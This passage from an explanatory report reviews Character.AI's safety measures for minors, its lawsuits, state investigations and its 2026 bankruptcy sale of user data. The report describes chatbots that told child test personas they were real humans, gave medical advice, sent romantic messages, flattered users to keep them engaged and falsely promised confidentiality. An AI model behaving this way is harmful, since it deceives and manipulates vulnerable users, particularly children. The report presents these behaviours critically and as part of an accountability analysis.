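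Critics are right that children could avoid the teen model by giving a false age, but it could still protect those who gave their real age. Nobody appears to have published how many did. Better age checks alone would have moved more children to a model that still sent romantic messages and dangerous advice to teen accounts.

The strongest evidence is that Characters contradicted the disclaimers by claiming to be real. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan who supported ParentsTogether Action's study, wrote that almost every companion "claimed that it was real", and called this "a red flag for product safety". Common Sense Media found such claims on every one of its test accounts, although Characters also said many times that they were not human. A Character may claim to be human as part of a story, but one "dermatologist" gave a 13-year-old persona medical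 advice and then said it was a real person.

The company had tried to address this problem with new disclaimers, but Common Sense Media's testers stopped noticing the general one as they used the service. They noticed a further warning, hidden behind a small arrow, only when they were writing their assessment. The company could have done more by training the teen model to answer honestly when a user sincerely asked whether it was human.

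Radesky also argued that companions that are always available and always agree can displace the friction of real friendships, which teenagers learn from. She thought lonely teenagers were most at risk of becoming dependent. Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina argued similarly on *60 Minutes* that the chatbots' flattery exploits children's vulnerabilities to keep them engaged. A filter for forbidden content does little about this, because messages such as "I missed you" contain nothing forbidden.

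Despite the hourly notice, the service also sent teenagers notifications to bring them back. After one researcher left a conversation, a chatbot called "Enticed Stepsister" sent several, including one saying that "she was growing impatient". ParentsTogether Action's study wasn't a good test of the hourly notice, because its planned sessions lasted an hour at most. It also couldn't show whether real teenagers became dependent, because the testers were adults playing children. The tests support the criticism of the design, but the size of the harm remains uncertain.

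Critics say the company acted only after harm and publicity. Common Sense Media described the teen guardrails as a reaction to the lawsuits. Coleman called the company's later restrictions on minors "late, vague, and voluntary". The company replied in a statement to *60 Minutes* that it has "always prioritized safety for all users".

The dates mostly support the critics, since the teen model came more than two years after the service opened and only after Garcia sued. The company had hired a head of trust and safety before her lawsuit, so not all of its safety work was a response to the suit. The measures were also voluntary, as Coleman said. That still worried attorneys general in October 2026, when 40 of them warned that a buyer of the bankrupt company could reverse its restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections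 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

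## What happened to the teen model, the lawsuits and the Texas investigation?

For less than a year, Character.AI relied on the teen model to make chat safe for minors. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with Characters by 25 November. It settled with Garcia and the Texas families in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. The Texas investigation has apparently produced no public result.

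### The end of open-ended chat

Teenagers kept their version of chat until the cut-off, but with a daily time limit. The limit started at two hours and was due to shrink over the following weeks, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). eSafety gives 25 November as the first day minors could no longer chat.

Minors could still reread old chats, create Characters, and make videos and streams. The company also offered them Stories. *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats* (Roth, 2025) described the feature as a "structured" format, like a choose-your-own-adventure book. A fixed structure should give a child fewer chances to build a relationship with a Character, but it doesn't determine what the stories contain. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman alleges that minors could use the feature to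 set up explicit and romantic scenarios.

Chat was the company's main product. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on the other features. But only about 10% of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anand had also told TechCrunch that earlier protections, such as the limits on romantic conversations, had already driven away much of the under-18 user base (*Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*). The ban therefore hurt the company's business less than it would have a year earlier.

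The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, was then investigating seven chatbot companies. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a Character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child. But Anand denied to Mashable that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns. He called the ban "the right thing to do" because the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers were unknown.

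The company accepted that content controls might not be enough even when they work perfectly, but it did not concede that its filters had failed. If such controls are not enough, a better teen model would not have solved the problem. This concern is close to Radesky's criticism of companions that are always available and always agree.

The decision is weak evidence about how often they failed. A company facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry had good reason to stop minors' chats even if the teen model worked fairly well. Anand's denial is also weak evidence, since the plaintiffs could have used an admission against the company.

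The company may not have retired the model. Its May 2026 guidelines still described a more conservative model for minors, which may have gone on to generate the text in features such as Stories.

Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step". She objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so, and pointed out that the features that make users emotionally dependent remained for adults. ParentsTogether also found it unclear how the company would enforce the ban.

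Jain also worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become attached to a Character. Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, thought the loss could put some of them at risk of self-harm or suicide and asked California to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company replied that it had consulted teen-safety experts, reduced chat time gradually, and given users lists of other forums and mental-health resources. Four weeks is a short time to wean someone off a daily habit, but a longer transition would have kept teenagers talking to a system that had sent testers dangerous advice.

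### The new age checks

A ban based only on declared age would have been easy to evade, so the company introduced age assurance, which means estimating or checking users' ages rather than just asking. It combined an in-house model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-verification service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Futurism reported that the in-house model analyses users' chats, among other things. If these tools can't determine a user's age, the company can ask for a face scan or an identity document. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age to Persona, which handles the documents.

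This fallback matters because even a good age model will misclassify many adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 million of 18 million users who declared an adult age are really minors. If the model flags 80% of those minors and 3% of the real adults, it catches 800,000 minors and misses 200,000. It also wrongly flags 510,000 adults, who then have to prove their age. The company could catch more minors by making the model stricter, but then more adults would have to show their passport to a stranger or leave.

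*60 Minutes* broadcast the best-known test of the new checks in December 2025. The researchers showed that someone could still get past the sign-up page with a false birthdate, which is a serious weakness if a child can then chat for days before the system identifies them as a minor.

The test is much weaker evidence about the in-house model. A tool that judges age partly from conversations has little data when an account is new. The researchers were also presumably adults, so a model that estimated their age correctly would have let them in. A better test would follow real teenagers' accounts for several weeks, with their parents' consent, and count how many the system identified. The company has apparently not published such results.

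### Garcia's case and the settlements

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway granted part of the defendants' motion to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit and denied the rest. She let the claims of product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment proceed, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Legal Newsline reported that she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

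The defendants had supported their First Amendment argument by comparing the case to an earlier one over an Ozzy Osbourne song about suicide. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech (AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*), but that right helps the company only if a chatbot's messages are speech. Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". They had to show how a chatbot's output was like songs or video games, not just that courts protect those works.

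Courthouse News overstated this as a ruling that language models "are not speech". Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualifier. She could have reached a different conclusion with more evidence about how the system worked.

In June 2025, the company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that the order could affect millions of Americans' access to information (MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). The case then settled before trial. Conway's view therefore remains preliminary and comes from a single trial court, so other judges can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

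Court records point to 7 January 2026 as the date of the settlement, though some news reports appeared a day later. A filing from 7 January shows that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to ABC 17 News. Conway's order dismissing the case has the same date, Legal Newsline reported. The parties had so far agreed only in principle and had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

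The defendants also settled four other lawsuits, in New York, Colorado and Texas. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) cites motions to pause the cases, including the one in Texas, and Fortune (2026) describes J.F.'s Texas case as one of those settled. B.R.'s family had sued in the same case, so the agreement presumably included them. Character.AI stayed online, although the Texas families had asked for an order to take it down.

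The terms are secret, and the defendants admitted no liability in the filings. No jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death or J.F.'s decline.

### What came of the Texas investigations?

Paxton opened a second inquiry on 18 August 2025, into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots. He said in his press release that the companies might have deceptively marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. He also objected that chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies logged conversations and used them for advertising and development. He sent the companies civil investigative demands, which legally require a company to hand over information.

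This was closer to the families' complaints than his first investigation was. It also concerned a problem the company had tried to fix in December 2024 by putting warnings on Characters that posed as therapists. A court would have had to decide whether such a warning was enough when the Character's tagline still claimed a licence.

Neither inquiry appears to have led to a lawsuit, settlement or fine against Character.AI by early December 2026. Paxton may still be investigating, since attorneys general often work on a case for years and don't have to announce closing it. The company said regulators' questions contributed to its ban on open-ended chat, so the Texas inquiries may have had some influence, though many other regulators were also asking questions by then.

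Other states have produced more results than Texas. According to the Illinois Attorney General, several states, including Illinois, began investigating after Garcia sued, and they identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Kentucky sued in January 2026. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general, not including Paxton, filed a joint notice with the court.

### The bankruptcy

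Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or, as in this case, looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the service down if nobody offered to keep it running. It did not say how much each problem had cost, and the settlements are secret, so it is hard to tell how far the lawsuits over minors contributed.

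The attorneys general filed their notice two days later, calling the company's voluntary restrictions on minors incomplete and reversible. They were also worried about the company's data, which included chats from 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18, and wanted any buyer to honour users' existing opt-outs, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026).

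Many users had reason to think their chats were private. The states cited a test by two consumer groups in which a Character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quotes this exchange and argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Jones argues that the company may have no right to sell the models if it trained them on data it had no right to collect, but does not show that it did so.

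The company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set for a sale, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). On 14 November, the company chose an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

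By late November, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, but Texas still had not joined (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations. The sale would also have included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

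Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's auction, scheduled for 1 December, with a higher bid and different terms. Character.AI announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International reported the cash part of the bid in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

| | Opening offer, November | Winning bid, December |
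|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | $24.7 million |
| Other payment | Taking on certain liabilities | Raises the total to over $32 million |
| Under-18 accounts and their data | Included | Excluded |
| Limits on the buyer's use of data | None | None announced |

Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The two bids total about $52 million, around 2% of the $2.7 billion value given for Google's 2024 deal in Garcia's complaint. The comparison is rough because Google also gained staff through its deal.

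Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it may not exclude every chat written by a child. A child who signed up with an adult's birthdate has an adult account unless the age checks caught it. Someone who joined at 16 in 2023 is an adult now, and the company has not said whether it will remove the chats they wrote as a minor. The buyer also gets the company's AI models, which may have been trained on minors' conversations.

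The states' warning about the restrictions on minors has not been resolved. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to its safety standards, but it has not announced any term that would stop the new owner from giving teenagers open-ended chat again. The states argue that their consumer-protection and chatbot laws require safeguards no matter who owns the service. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It planned hearings on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete the sale around the end of the month.
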